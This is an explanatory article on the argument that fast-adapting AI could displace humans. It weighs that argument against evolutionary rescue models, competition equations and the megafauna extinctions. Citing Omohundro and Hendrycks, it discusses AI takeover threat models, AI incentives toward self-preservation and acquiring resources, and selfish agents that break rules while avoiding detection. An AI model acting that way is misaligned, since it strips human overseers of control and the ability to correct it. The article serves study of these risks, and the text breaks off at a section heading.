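# Whether Advanced AI Could Displace Humans as a Faster-Adapting Successor

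## What is the argument that a faster-adapting AI could displace humans?

Long before artificial intelligence (AI) systems could write, program, plan or prove theorems, some writers argued that machines could take over the position humans now hold on Earth, roughly as humans took it from other large animals. The argument borrows from evolutionary biology. A species sometimes dies out because it adapts too slowly to a change in its surroundings or to an abler competitor. On this view, advanced AI may be such a competitor for humans, and its main advantage would be how fast it changes.

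In this argument, displacement means humans losing their place as the dominant agent on Earth, whether or not they go extinct. A successor is an agent or population that takes over the resources and decisions an earlier one controlled. Adaptation is a change in behaviour or form that improves survival or growth in new conditions. It can come from genes, learning, culture or design.

### The premises

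Different authors put the argument differently, but most versions fit this outline:

1. *Ability.* AI systems will match or exceed human abilities in most of the work on which the human position rests.
2. *Speed.* AI systems change far faster than people and their institutions can.
3. *Conflict.* AI systems will want, or will simply use, things that humans need, such as energy, land, income and the authority to decide.
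4. *Delay.* Humans will not adjust to AI systems, or stop them, in time.
5. *Displacement.* So humans lose their place.

Speed matters to the argument because it supports the delay premise. People usually deal with a rival by noticing it, learning about it and restraining it, which takes time. But speed alone is not enough for an AI to displace humans. Influenza viruses evolve far faster than people do, but they have not taken over the planet because they lack the abilities to run it. A fast, capable AI would also have little reason to displace humans if it used nothing they needed. Someone can therefore accept every claim about how fast AI changes and still reject the conclusion, for instance by holding that a working off-switch stops a fast system as well as a slow one.

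The outline also depends on an unstated assumption that AI systems could keep running without people. Systems that needed people to maintain them could not outlast humans, even if they came to rule them.

| Step | Questions that decide it |
|---|---|
| Ability | What can AI systems do now? Could they keep themselves going without people? |
| Speed | How much faster does AI change than people and institutions? |
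| Conflict | Do AI systems evolve in the sense the argument needs? Under what conditions could humans and AI coexist? |
| Delay | When does a species die out because it adapts too slowly? What happened to other species when humans were the newcomer? Does the faster side always win a contest of pursuit and evasion? |
| Displacement | Would being outcompeted by AI mean extinction? |

Measurement can settle much about ability and speed, at least for present systems. The claims about conflict and delay are forecasts based mostly on what has happened to other species, so they also depend on how well comparisons with evolution and extinction hold for AI.

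The evidence on AI's abilities has changed quickly. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that roughly 10,000 AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts this episode and describes research systems that rewrite their own code, test the results and keep the changes that work. The mathematical claim is OpenAI's own, and producing a proof that software can check is easier than running a power grid or a government.

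### Selection, learning and design

Natural selection changes a population when some heritable variants leave more copies than others. For example, a shampoo against head lice stops working in a town because a few lice happened to carry resistance, survived the treatment, and left offspring that took over. No individual louse learned to resist the shampoo. This kind of genetic adaptation can only spread variants that already exist or arise by chance.

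Learning happens within one lifetime. A cyclist who finds a shorter way to work has adapted in a morning, without any change in her genes. Her children do not inherit the route, but she can teach it to them. Passing on knowledge through teaching and copying is called cultural evolution. In designed adaptation, someone plans the change. For example, a phone maker finds a fault, works out a fix and includes it in the next update, which changes millions of phones overnight.

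A lineage is a line of descent. An AI lineage consists of the running copies and successive versions that share a model family or training recipe. A generation is one cycle from parent to offspring, which takes roughly 25 years in humans. For AI, a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year in the formal models of human-AI coevolution.

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, who work on finance and evolutionary models at MIT, compare three ways a population might adapt after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, each individual's behaviour is fixed at birth, and the population adapts only through selection. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and their offspring inherit what they learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them, keep the best and decide how much of this searching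 to do. Lo and Zhao prove that, in their model, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest, provided that learning is effective enough. Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if well-suited individuals are rare at the start. The model describes a simplified population whose members choose between two actions. The results give a reason to expect designed change to be faster than genetic change, but they do not measure the speed of any actual AI system.

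### One agent or many

In one version of the argument, a single AI system becomes far more capable than anyone else, improves itself and acts before people can respond. The premise that it would conflict with humans then depends on its goals. The standard reason for worry is that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) traces a form of this idea to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that capable goal-directed systems may develop incentives to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Natural selection is not essential to this version, because it acts on populations and this version involves only one agent, without rivals or offspring.

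The other version has many AI systems, made by many developers and shaped by competition. These systems could displace humans without any of them wanting power, if companies and armies keep copying whatever performs best and the best performers happen to be the ones that take over more human work and accept fewer limits. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, defends this version in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects many systems rather than one because many useful AIs already exist, because they have been improving step by step, and because armies, companies and private individuals want different things from them.

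The two versions of the argument call for different remedies. If the danger lies in one system, making that system safe removes it. If it lies in a population of systems, a careful developer can make its own systems fully safe and still see less careful rivals' products spread further. But a population shaped by competition also gives people more places to intervene, since for now they choose which systems to buy, copy and retire. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, draws a related distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The population version of the displacement argument needs something close to the ecosystem case, or at least breeders whose competition with each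 other keeps them from breeding for safety.

### Extinction, decline, or survival without influence

Displacement could mean quite different futures. Humans might die out, persist in much smaller numbers, or live on, perhaps comfortably, while AI systems make every important decision. Writers often fail to distinguish these outcomes. Szathmáry, in a statement from his institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, warned that evolvable AI could "replace or at least dominate humans". The difference matters because humans could survive being dominated.

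Humans surviving but losing their influence is the outcome that requires the weakest assumptions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how this could happen without violence. People hand over one task after another because it is convenient, lose the skills they no longer use, and end up unable to take the work back. For humans to go extinct, AI systems would also have to use so much of what humans live on that too little remains, or something would have to kill people outright. The paper argues that this would not require hostility, and gives the example of humans, who helped drive woolly mammoths and Neanderthals to extinction and often harmed other species by putting their own goals first.

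Decline receives less attention, although it is the outcome that fits most naturally into population models. In Lo and Zhao's coevolution model, humans can die out when AI can grow without their help. Under the model's assumptions, AI cannot drive humans to extinction if it still needs human help to recover from failures. Some biologists doubt that one side has to replace the other. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, presents Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg's suggestion that humans and AI might merge into one evolutionary individual, as two microbes once did to form the complex cell. They offer it as speculation.

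### From Butler to the "invasive species"

Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, complain that current debates rarely look back beyond the first digital computers of the 1940s and 1950s. The idea of machines that reproduce and evolve is older. In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, an Englishman living in New Zealand, sent the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius.

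Butler based his argument on the claim that machinery had advanced in "gigantic strides", from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, while animals and plants progressed slowly. He suggested that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection did for living things. As engineers gave machines more power to regulate themselves, that power would become for them what intellect had been for humans, and so "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler's version has all the main parts of the later argument except a mechanism by which machines would improve without engineers.

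Butler described a future in which humans survive but lose their influence. He thought they would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans, and would probably be better off for it. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people to build, feed and repair them. This is an odd argument for kindness, since farmers depend on cattle and still slaughter them. Butler's reply was that meat-eating had on balance made animals happier, and that machines could not eat people anyway. Dependence more directly supports the claim that machines would have a use for living humans. Butler also saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. Lo and Zhao open their coevolution paper with his sentence about kindness and answer that dependence favours helpful AI only if people direct their support to the systems that help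 them, and only while those systems need the support.

Butler predicted a mild servitude but ended the letter by demanding the destruction of every machine. If that was impossible, he wrote, the servitude had already begun. He later reworked the material in a darker tone for his novel *Erewhon*, which Osborne dates to 1872 in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, describes how the novel portrays machines as parasites that benefit from people's unwitting help.

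The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin supplied the missing mechanism more than a century later. *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin, 1990) forecast that a new class of organisms, first designed by humans but able to reproduce and evolve, would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. Cultural change had taken humans to the Moon in perhaps fifty thousand years, a very short time by the standards of genetic evolution. Farmer and Belin attributed this speed to people passing on what they learn and innovating by design instead of by random guessing. Artificial organisms able to rewrite their own plans would design and pass on changes to their bodies as well as their ideas. The claim that such organisms would bring a comparable acceleration is a fairly direct inference from the observation that culture changes faster than genes.

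Farmer and Belin's timetable was weaker. They extended a trend in which computing power grew about a thousandfold every twenty years, and expected machines to have roughly the raw power of a human brain by about 2025. They noted that if their estimate of the brain's power was off by a factor of a thousand, the date would move by only twenty years. But they admitted that software was much harder to predict and would probably limit progress more than hardware. Their attitude also differed from that of most later writers. They thought humans might be "the first species to create its own successor", and that this could be a disaster or humanity's finest creation, depending on how people shaped it. They feared military use most, because self-reproducing weapons might be impossible to dismantle even after everyone agreed to do so.

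Hendrycks made the idea an explicit argument about competition. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. If AI systems meet these conditions, which critics dispute, selection will influence which systems become common. Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. He concludes from these two claims that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. For example, he compares two business agents, one that never breaks the law and one that only avoids getting caught. The second has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and firms under pressure will copy it.

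When Lewontin's conditions hold, selection will occur, but they don't determine which traits it favours. In AI, that depends on what buyers, regulators and developers reward. Hendrycks knows this and devotes much of his paper to countermeasures, but he infers that selection leads to selfishness from examples such as lions, cuckoos and companies, and does not prove it.

Hendrycks estimates that microprocessors run a million to a billion times faster than neurons, so that at the lower figure an AI could do the equivalent of eleven days of thinking in one second. But a system can think quickly without adapting. In a story he labels hypothetical, he suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. If a generation lasts between three months and a year, an eighty-year life spans only 80 to 320 of them. That is still far more than the three or four human generations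 in the same period, but it gives selection far fewer generations in which to act than he suggests. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, a short version for *TIME*, Hendrycks (2023) makes the more restrained claim that fruit flies can show meaningful evolutionary change in fewer than ten generations and that AI systems could adapt faster than fruit flies. He also warns there that humans may be on a path toward "being supplanted as the earth's dominant species", a form of displacement that need not mean extinction.

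The phrase "invasive species" comes from the *Overview* that Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside in the same year. They ask the reader to imagine a new kind of human that does not die of old age, thinks and acts 30 per cent faster each year, and can instantly produce adult offspring for a few thousand dollars. At that rate, its speed would double in under three years and reach about 190 times the original in twenty. They argue that such a species would clearly come to have more influence over the future, and so AIs "could become like an invasive species" and outcompete humans, who would end up a "displaced, second-class species".

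The thought experiment shows how much an advantage in speed and copying could matter if everything else were equal. It is based on facts about computers, such as processor speed, memory and ease of copying, and includes no data on biological invasions. It also assumes what the argument has to establish, that the newcomers can survive and multiply on their own. Rats that reach an island need nothing from the birds already there, whereas people build AI systems, supply their electricity and decide where they run. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this when they say that humans' only advantage is having the first move. They think humans are rapidly losing that advantage because of the race among developers.

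## When does a species die out because it adapts too slowly?

Slow adaptation kills a population only if its numbers fall to zero before it can adapt enough to recover. When conditions turn against a population, its numbers start to fall, and natural selection favours the individuals that cope best. If those individuals multiply quickly enough, the population shrinks for a while and then grows back, which biologists call evolutionary rescue. The delay premise amounts to saying that humans will not recover in a comparable way, so it matters why rescue fails in other species.

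### The race between decline and adaptation

*Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (Chevin and Bridle, 2025) credits the term to Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt, who set out the basic model in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995). In the model, a population has a trait, such as body size, for which one value is best. A sudden change in the environment shifts that value. Most individuals are now poorly suited to their surroundings and leave, on average, less than one surviving descendant each, so the population shrinks. Each generation, selection closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between the population's average trait value and the new best value. The fraction is larger when individuals differ more in ways they can pass on.

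Gomulkiewicz and Holt chose a danger threshold instead of trying to predict when the last individual would die. Below this population size, inbreeding or a run of bad luck could easily wipe out the population. They compared how long the population takes to fall to that size with how long selection takes to make it grow again. If the fall takes less time, extinction is likely. Gomulkiewicz and Houle (2009), in *Demographic and Genetic Constraints on Evolution*, name three quantities that decide the result: how fast the population declines at first, how far it starts above the danger threshold, and how much heritable variation it has in the trait that matters. They add that a population may have enough variation to reach the new optimum eventually but die out first.

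A simplified version of the race shows how much can depend on a small difference in speed. Suppose that a population's growth rate starts at −s per generation and that adaptation raises it by a in every generation. If the population starts with N₀ members, then after t generations it has

N(t) = N₀ exp(−st + at²/2)

It stops shrinking when the growth rate reaches zero, which takes s/a generations. At that point its size is

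N(min) = N₀ exp(−s²/2a)

With s = 0.1, the population loses nearly 10 per cent of its members in the first generation. The table gives the population's low point for several cases.

| Starting size | Initial decline (s) | Improvement per generation (a) | Generations until the low point | Size at the low point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 67 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 200 | 0.45 |
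| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 200 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 100 | 821 |

In the top row, the population falls to about 67, then takes another hundred generations to return to 10,000. If it adapts half as fast, fewer than one individual is left at the low point, so the population has died out. Halving the speed of adaptation doubles the exponent, which squares the surviving fraction, reducing it from about one in 150 to about one in 22,000. Starting with a hundred times as many individuals only partly makes up for this. Halving the initial decline, s, helps far more because s is squared in the formula.

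Even 67 survivors may be too few. To stay above a danger threshold N(q), the population needs

a > s²/(2 ln(N₀/N(q)))

If the threshold is 100 individuals, a population of 10,000 with s = 0.1 has to improve its growth rate by at least 0.0011 per generation, slightly more than in the top row. This example makes an important simplification by treating the improvement as constant. In Gomulkiewicz and Holt's model, the growth rate improves fastest at first, then more slowly as the population nears the new optimum, and cannot exceed a fixed maximum.

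The speed of adaptation depends on where the useful variants come from. Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, studied populations that a single gene can save. Suppose a population of 10,000 shrinks by 1 per cent per generation, and one birth in a million produces a mutation whose carriers increase by 2 per cent per generation instead. The chance that a new mutation saves the population is only about 4 per cent. If the decline is twice as fast and the mutation gives the same relative advantage, the chance drops to about 1 per cent. A shrinking population has fewer and fewer births, so a mutation that saves it usually appears early, if it appears at all. The chance is higher, roughly one in ten with the slower decline, if the population already carries variants that had no effect before the environment changed but now help. Orr and Unckless (2014),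 in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, again studied single-gene rescue and derived the U-shaped curve that the size of a rescued population follows.

These times are in generations. A hundred generations take about two days for a bacterium that divides every half hour, and about 2,500 years for humans.

### When the environment keeps changing

A single shock changes the best value of a trait once, but a warming climate changes it every year. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch in 1995, worked out what happens when this value moves at a constant rate. The population's average trait lags behind it. If the best value moves slowly, the lag settles at a constant size and the population survives, though the lag causes some deaths. Above a critical rate, the lag grows every generation until the population can no longer replace itself.

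Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, give an approximate formula for the critical rate, which holds unless the population is tiny or selection is extremely weak:

κ(c) ≈ V(G) √(2 ln b / V(S))

Here V(G) is the genetic variance of the trait, b is the number of offspring per individual, and V(S) is larger when a given mismatch does less harm. Doubling the genetic variance doubles the fastest rate of change the population can tolerate. Having four offspring instead of two raises that limit by only about 41 per cent. A larger V(S) lowers the limit, because weak selection moves the population slowly.

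Population size does not appear in the formula, but it affects the genetic variance. Small populations lose variants by chance, so they adapt more slowly, fall further behind, shrink and lose still more variants. For populations of up to a few hundred, Bürger and Krall consider extinction almost certain even if the optimum moves each generation by just a few per cent of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals typically differ from the average). At 10 per cent or more, even a large population may not last long. A large population is therefore better protection against a single shock than against continuous change.

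A population's current size can also be a misleading sign of its safety. In the Bürger-Lynch model, a population headed for extinction first stays at full size while its capacity to replace losses declines. Its numbers fall only once that capacity is gone, and this second phase is usually much shorter than the first.

More recent estimates of the critical rate are low. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) simulated about 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, with heritability, mutation and other properties drawn from the ranges measured in nature. Only 5.1 per cent of populations kept up with their environment for the full 240,000 generations, and the median time to extinction was 141 generations. From the survivors, Pagel and colleagues estimated the sustainable rate for most species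 at no more than 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, where Bürger and Lynch had suggested around 10 per cent, and possibly as little as 1. They think species with generations longer than about four years may be especially at risk from climate change.

The simulation followed one trait at a time and left out any adjustment that individuals make within their own lives. Great tits, for example, lay their eggs earlier in warm springs. A model that includes this adjustment predicts that the birds could cope with warming of almost 0.5°C a year, compared with 0.028°C a year without it. Pagel and colleagues doubt the higher figure because the model assumes that flexible behaviour has no drawbacks and still works in extreme conditions.

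### Tests in yeast and bacteria

With microbes, researchers can watch populations survive or die out within days. In 2009 Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez, biologists at McGill University, exposed hundreds of yeast populations of different sizes to concentrations of salt that would normally kill yeast. They also estimated how often mutations occurred that could rescue a population. As the theory predicts, there was a clear size threshold. A population had to be large enough that it included some resistant cells from the start and that those cells were not lost by chance. Rescued populations could recover within 25 generations.

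A large population is more likely to survive, but it can still die out. *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* describes a similar test in which bacteria faced the antibiotic streptomycin. Of the 48 large populations, 25 survived, compared with only 3 of the 47 small ones, which grew in less than a seventh of the volume. Survival varied little across the four doses tested.

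Later work showed that survival depends on the speed of environmental change as well as population size. In *Adaptation and evolutionary rescue in metapopulations experiencing environmental deterioration*, Bell and Gonzalez (2011) used a robot to track more than 2,000 yeast populations, arranged in groups, over months of worsening salt stress. According to McGill University, rescue depended on how severe the change was, how quickly it came, and how much salt the yeast had already been exposed to. Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate*, also concluded that rescue depends on slower environmental change. So a population that would die in a sudden change may survive the same change if it comes gradually, which fits the idea of a race.

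These experiments are good evidence that rescue happens and that the models are right about its main causes. They are weaker evidence of how often it happens outside the laboratory, especially in large animals, which have far smaller populations and far longer generations. The review *Evolutionary rescue* points out that few experiments have allowed populations to decline to extinction. Chevin and Bridle emphasize that new mutations can rescue a population only in a fairly narrow band of conditions, where the stress is harsh enough that the population would die out without them but mild enough that they can still save it.

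### Competition for the same resource

Salt kills yeast without needing anything the yeast needs. The comparison of AI with an invasive species involves a different threat, a rival that uses up what the older population lives on. The standard model of this comes from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed it in the 1920s. For two species with N₁ and N₂ members, the equations are

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − c₁₁N₁ − c₁₂N₂)

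dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − c₂₁N₁ − c₂₂N₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each species would grow with unlimited resources. c₁₁ measures how much each member of species 1 slows the growth of its own species, and c₁₂ measures how much each member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1. Likewise, c₂₂ and c₂₁ measure how much each member of species 2 and species 1 slows the growth of species 2. Alone, species 1 levels off at 1/c₁₁ members.

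To test whether species 1 can survive, suppose that it is very rare while species 2 has reached its full size of 1/c₂₂. Species 1 then grows at the rate r₁(1 − c₁₂/c₂₂), which is positive only if c₂₂ is larger than c₁₂. Likewise, species 2 can recover from rarity only if c₁₁ is larger than c₂₁. If both conditions hold, the species coexist, because each recovers whenever it becomes rare. If only one holds, the species that can recover eliminates the other, which ecologists call competitive exclusion. If neither holds, the species that starts with a large enough advantage in numbers eliminates the other.

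Two species can coexist when each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's, which usually happens when they live on partly different resources. Niche overlap is the extent to which two species use the same resources in the same way. When overlap is low, a new member of species 2 mostly takes food from other members of species 2. If overlap is complete, it takes just as much from species 1, and even a slight advantage in using the resource can then be enough for one species to displace the other.

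The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in the conditions for coexistence. They affect how soon the outcome is reached and, if the outcome depends on a head start, which species gets it. Suppose that each species alone would reach 1,000 members and that each member holds back the other species half as much as its own. Both settle at about 667, even if one multiplies a hundred times as fast as the other. If instead each member of species 2 holds back species 1 by 20 per cent more than its own species, and each member of species 1 holds back species 2 by 20 per cent less than its own, species 1 dies out however fast it breeds.

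The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause tested these ideas in the 1930s with *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria and yeast. *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum* each did well alone in a tube. When he put them together, *aurelia* survived and *caudatum* disappeared. But *caudatum* could live with a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, because they fed in different parts of the tube, *caudatum* mostly on bacteria suspended in the liquid and *bursaria* mostly on yeast near the bottom. Whether *caudatum* survived therefore depended on how much its rival's diet overlapped with its own.

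Faster reproduction can still drive a competitor extinct when everything else is equal. In *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, Stevenson (2022) simulated two kinds of forager that differed only in how readily they reproduced. In a constant environment, ten fast breeders entering a population of a hundred slow ones drove the slow ones extinct in every run, taking an average of 654 generations for the fastest invader. Both kinds shared one food and the same space, so the slow breeders had no resource of their own to survive on.

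The results changed when Stevenson added winters. The slow breeders competed less among themselves and built up reserves during the summer, while the fast breeders ate nearly everything they found. In one version with harsh winters, the fast breeders eventually died out even with no slow breeders present, whereas the slow breeders lasted for more than a million generations. The two could also coexist within narrow ranges of conditions. A faster competitor can therefore lose its advantage when success depends on surviving bad years.

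### Escape to another resource

In the Lotka-Volterra equations, each species has a fixed effect on the other. In real populations these effects can evolve, so the speed of adaptation matters for competition. A species may become better at exploiting the shared resource. It may also come to rely on a different resource, which reduces its overlap with the other species.

The second route can save the weaker competitor without making it stronger. Suppose species 1, the loser in the last numerical example, shifts much of its diet to a food that species 2 rarely eats. Each member of species 2 now holds back species 1 only 60 per cent as much as it holds back its own species, and each member of species 1 holds back species 2 only 40 per cent as much as its own. The two now coexist, with about 789 members of species 2 and 526 of species 1, down from its original 1,000.

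Biologists call it character displacement when competition makes two species' traits diverge. In Shirani and Miller's model (*Competition, Trait Variance Dynamics, and the Evolution of a Species' Range*, 2021), two species compete less as their traits move apart, because their uses of a common resource overlap less. Shirani and Miller note that an earlier model by Ted Case and Mark Taper had already produced character displacement between species living in the same place. In *Effects of resource competition on evolution and adaptive radiation*, Koniakhin (2019) simulated competing species that mutate and split. A single species ended up holding the resource when there was only one. With several steady resources, species specialised very quickly, and in unstable conditions they did better by eating a bit of everything.

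A species can survive a stronger competitor if there is some resource the competitor does not also take over, and if it switches to that resource before its numbers run out. Switching in time is another case of evolutionary rescue, with the competitor causing the decline. Whether such a resource exists does not depend on how fast the weaker species adapts, so if the competitor can use every available resource better, fast adaptation only postpones exclusion.

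It therefore matters which resources humans and AI share. People can reduce the overlap by moving to work that AI systems do badly, but only for as long as the systems remain bad at it. Land and energy would be harder to give up. AI systems change faster than people, but that does not determine how large the overlap will be.

### Where humans do not fit the models

The rescue models treat adaptation as a change in inherited traits. At 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, and 25 years to a generation, a human trait would take between 625 and 1,250 years to move by one standard deviation. If humans could adapt to AI only in this way, the delay premise would be very hard to deny. But people would rely on learning and cultural evolution rather than genetic change, and these can work much faster. The great tits are a modest example of how much it can matter that individuals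 change their behaviour during their lives. It is therefore unsafe to apply the critical rates for genetic adaptation to humans. Human learning may still be too slow, and laws and institutions in particular often take years to change.

The models also leave out foresight. Selection acts on yeast only after salt has begun to do damage, but people can act while they are still in a strong position. The simplified race suggests that acting early would help a lot. In the second row of the table, where the population dies out, halving the initial decline would leave 821 survivors even if later adaptation were no faster. But foresight helps only if people act on it, and competition among AI developers makes that harder. The lag in the Bürger-Lynch model is another reason for caution, since very little time may be left once losses are visible.

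Both kinds of rescue model assume that the environment changes once, or at a steady rate, whatever the population does. Unlike a species facing a warming climate, people have some control over the rate of change, because they build the AI systems they might have to adapt to. But developers can also improve an AI system until it gets around an obstacle that people have put in its way, whereas salt does not become more toxic when yeast becomes resistant to it. Dropping the assumption of a fixed threat therefore does not always favour humans.

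The competition equations fit the present situation worse than the rescue models do. They describe two competing populations that can each survive without the other, but AI systems still depend on people. The test for exclusion starts from a world that AI has filled and where humans are rare, which cannot exist as long as AI systems need large numbers of people.

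## What happened to other species when humans were the newcomer?

Humans have been the more capable newcomer on most of the world's land. When people spread from Africa to Australia, the Americas and finally the remote islands, most of the large animals there died out. People who worry about AI often cite this record. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer using the name kpurens, concludes from it that intelligent newcomers can exterminate other species, that they do so quickly, and that their direct competitors are at greatest risk. There is good evidence that people exterminated other species, but much weaker evidence that they usually did so quickly or by competing with them.

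### Losses by continent

Megafauna are large land animals, usually those above about 45 kilograms. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews what happened to them over roughly the past 50,000 years. Of 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two kinds of wild cattle. The 46 that died out include mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Few species of small animals, plants or sea life went extinct in the same period. No other wave of extinctions in the past 66 million years fell so heavily on large animals.

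The table combines the review's dates with a standard count of the large-mammal genera (groups of closely related species) that each continent lost. The percentages are approximate.

| Region | When the losses occurred | Large-mammal genera lost | Had earlier human relatives lived there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Mostly 60,000–40,000 years ago | 88% | No |
| South America | From 20,000–15,000 years ago, the last about 7,000–5,000 years ago | 83% | No |
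| North America | As in South America | 72% | No |
| Eurasia | 60,000–5,000 years ago, at different times in different regions | 35% | Yes, in much of it |
| Africa | Spread over a longer period | 21% | Yes, from the beginning |

Islands generally lost their large animals later, about 7,500 years ago on Sardinia, 4,000 in the Antilles, 1,000 on Madagascar and 600 in New Zealand. According to Svenning and colleagues, wherever no earlier human relatives had lived, the well-dated extinctions always happened around or after the time modern humans arrived.

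### People or climate?

Researchers have argued about the cause of the extinctions for more than 200 years, and the serious candidates are people and climate. The extinctions happened at different times on different continents, which is hard to explain by climate, since a worldwide change should have hit them all at roughly the same time. Large animals had also survived many earlier ice ages, some with bigger ice sheets than the last one. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years without a break, and in North America for 16 million, before they vanished from both.

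Some of the most precise evidence comes from a fungus that grows on the droppings of large plant-eaters. It leaves spores in lake mud, so a drop in spores suggests a drop in animals. In eastern North America the spores declined about 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the sharp cold spell that many researchers had suspected as the cause. In Australia they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was changing little. Mastodon tusks show that in the last thousand years before the animals disappeared, they matured at younger and younger ages, the opposite of what a food shortage would be expected to cause.

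Svenning and colleagues conclude that people were the main cause of the megafauna extinctions and that climate contributed little. Many other researchers disagree. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) examined 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024. Of these, 23 per cent attributed the extinctions mainly to humans, 23 per cent mainly to climate and 20 per cent to a mixture. About a third named no main cause. Among the papers that took a position, support for climate fell from 44 per cent in 2010–2014 to 28 per cent in recent years. Most of that shift went to mixed explanations.

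Counting papers can't settle whether humans or climate were more to blame, and some of the disagreement comes from what each group studies. In ecology journals, papers naming humans as the main cause outnumber those naming climate by about two to one, and the ratio is reversed in journals on the geology and climate of the period. More than half of the archaeology papers name no main cause. Almost every study of islands attributes the losses to people, whereas most studies of the Arctic attribute them to climate, and both could be right about their own regions.

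The worldwide pattern of extinctions is hard to explain without people, but it is still unclear how much climate contributed. If people only finished off herds that a changing climate had already weakened, the extinctions are less useful as evidence of what a newcomer such as AI could do to a healthy species.

### Alroy's simulated hunters

In 2001 John Alroy of the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested whether hunting alone could have caused the extinctions in North America. He simulated a human population spreading across the continent among 41 species of large plant-eaters. The hunters killed whatever animals they met, without favoring big ones, and could also live on plants and small game. Alroy assumed that the human population grew slowly and that people put little effort into hunting.

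*Humans Hunted Mammals to Extinction in North America* (Gallessich, 2001) dates the extinctions that Alroy modelled to between 13,000 and 12,000 years ago. Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction* reports that Alroy's simulation correctly predicted whether 32 of 41 species would survive. The best-fitting version got 34 right. In that version, half of the extinctions took less than 895 years, and people ended up at a density of about 28 per 100 square kilometres, with only 30 per cent of their calories coming from large animals. The score is less impressive because most of the 41 species did die out, so predicting that all of them would die out would also have done well.

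Even light hunting can drive a slow-breeding species to extinction. Suppose hunters kill 6 per cent of every species each year. A deer population that can grow by 30 per cent a year easily makes up the loss. A mammoth-like species that can grow by only 5 per cent a year shrinks by about 1 per cent annually, and a population of 10,000 is gone in roughly 900 years. Someone who hunted these animals for thirty years would see the herds shrink by about a quarter, and might well blame bad luck or the weather.

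A predator that lives on a single prey species goes hungry when that prey becomes scarce, which gives the prey a chance to recover. Alroy's hunters could also eat plants and small game, so their numbers didn't fall as mammoths became scarce, and they kept killing the last mammoths they came across. An AI population that still needed people would be more like the predator with a single prey species.

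Critics objected that the simulated animals never learned to avoid people. When they reran a simplified version with one prey species, the outcome depended heavily on this assumption. The model also confined each species to the range suggested by its fossils but let people go anywhere, so the animals could not retreat. A simulation like this can show that hunting would have been enough to cause the extinctions, but not that it did cause them.

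The timing also counts against the fastest version of the hunting theory, in which a small group of people swept through a continent and exterminated its large animals almost at once. Svenning and colleagues reject this "blitzkrieg" version, although they are convinced that people were responsible. Sites where people killed now-extinct animals span about 10,000 years in South America, and in many regions people and their prey overlapped for millennia. Extinction was faster in New Zealand, where the moas, giant flightless birds, died out within a couple of centuries of the first Polynesian settlement. kpurens's claim that extinctions followed human arrival "suddenly and with little delay" is true of some islands but wrong for much of the mainland.

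### Did the animals lack time to adapt?

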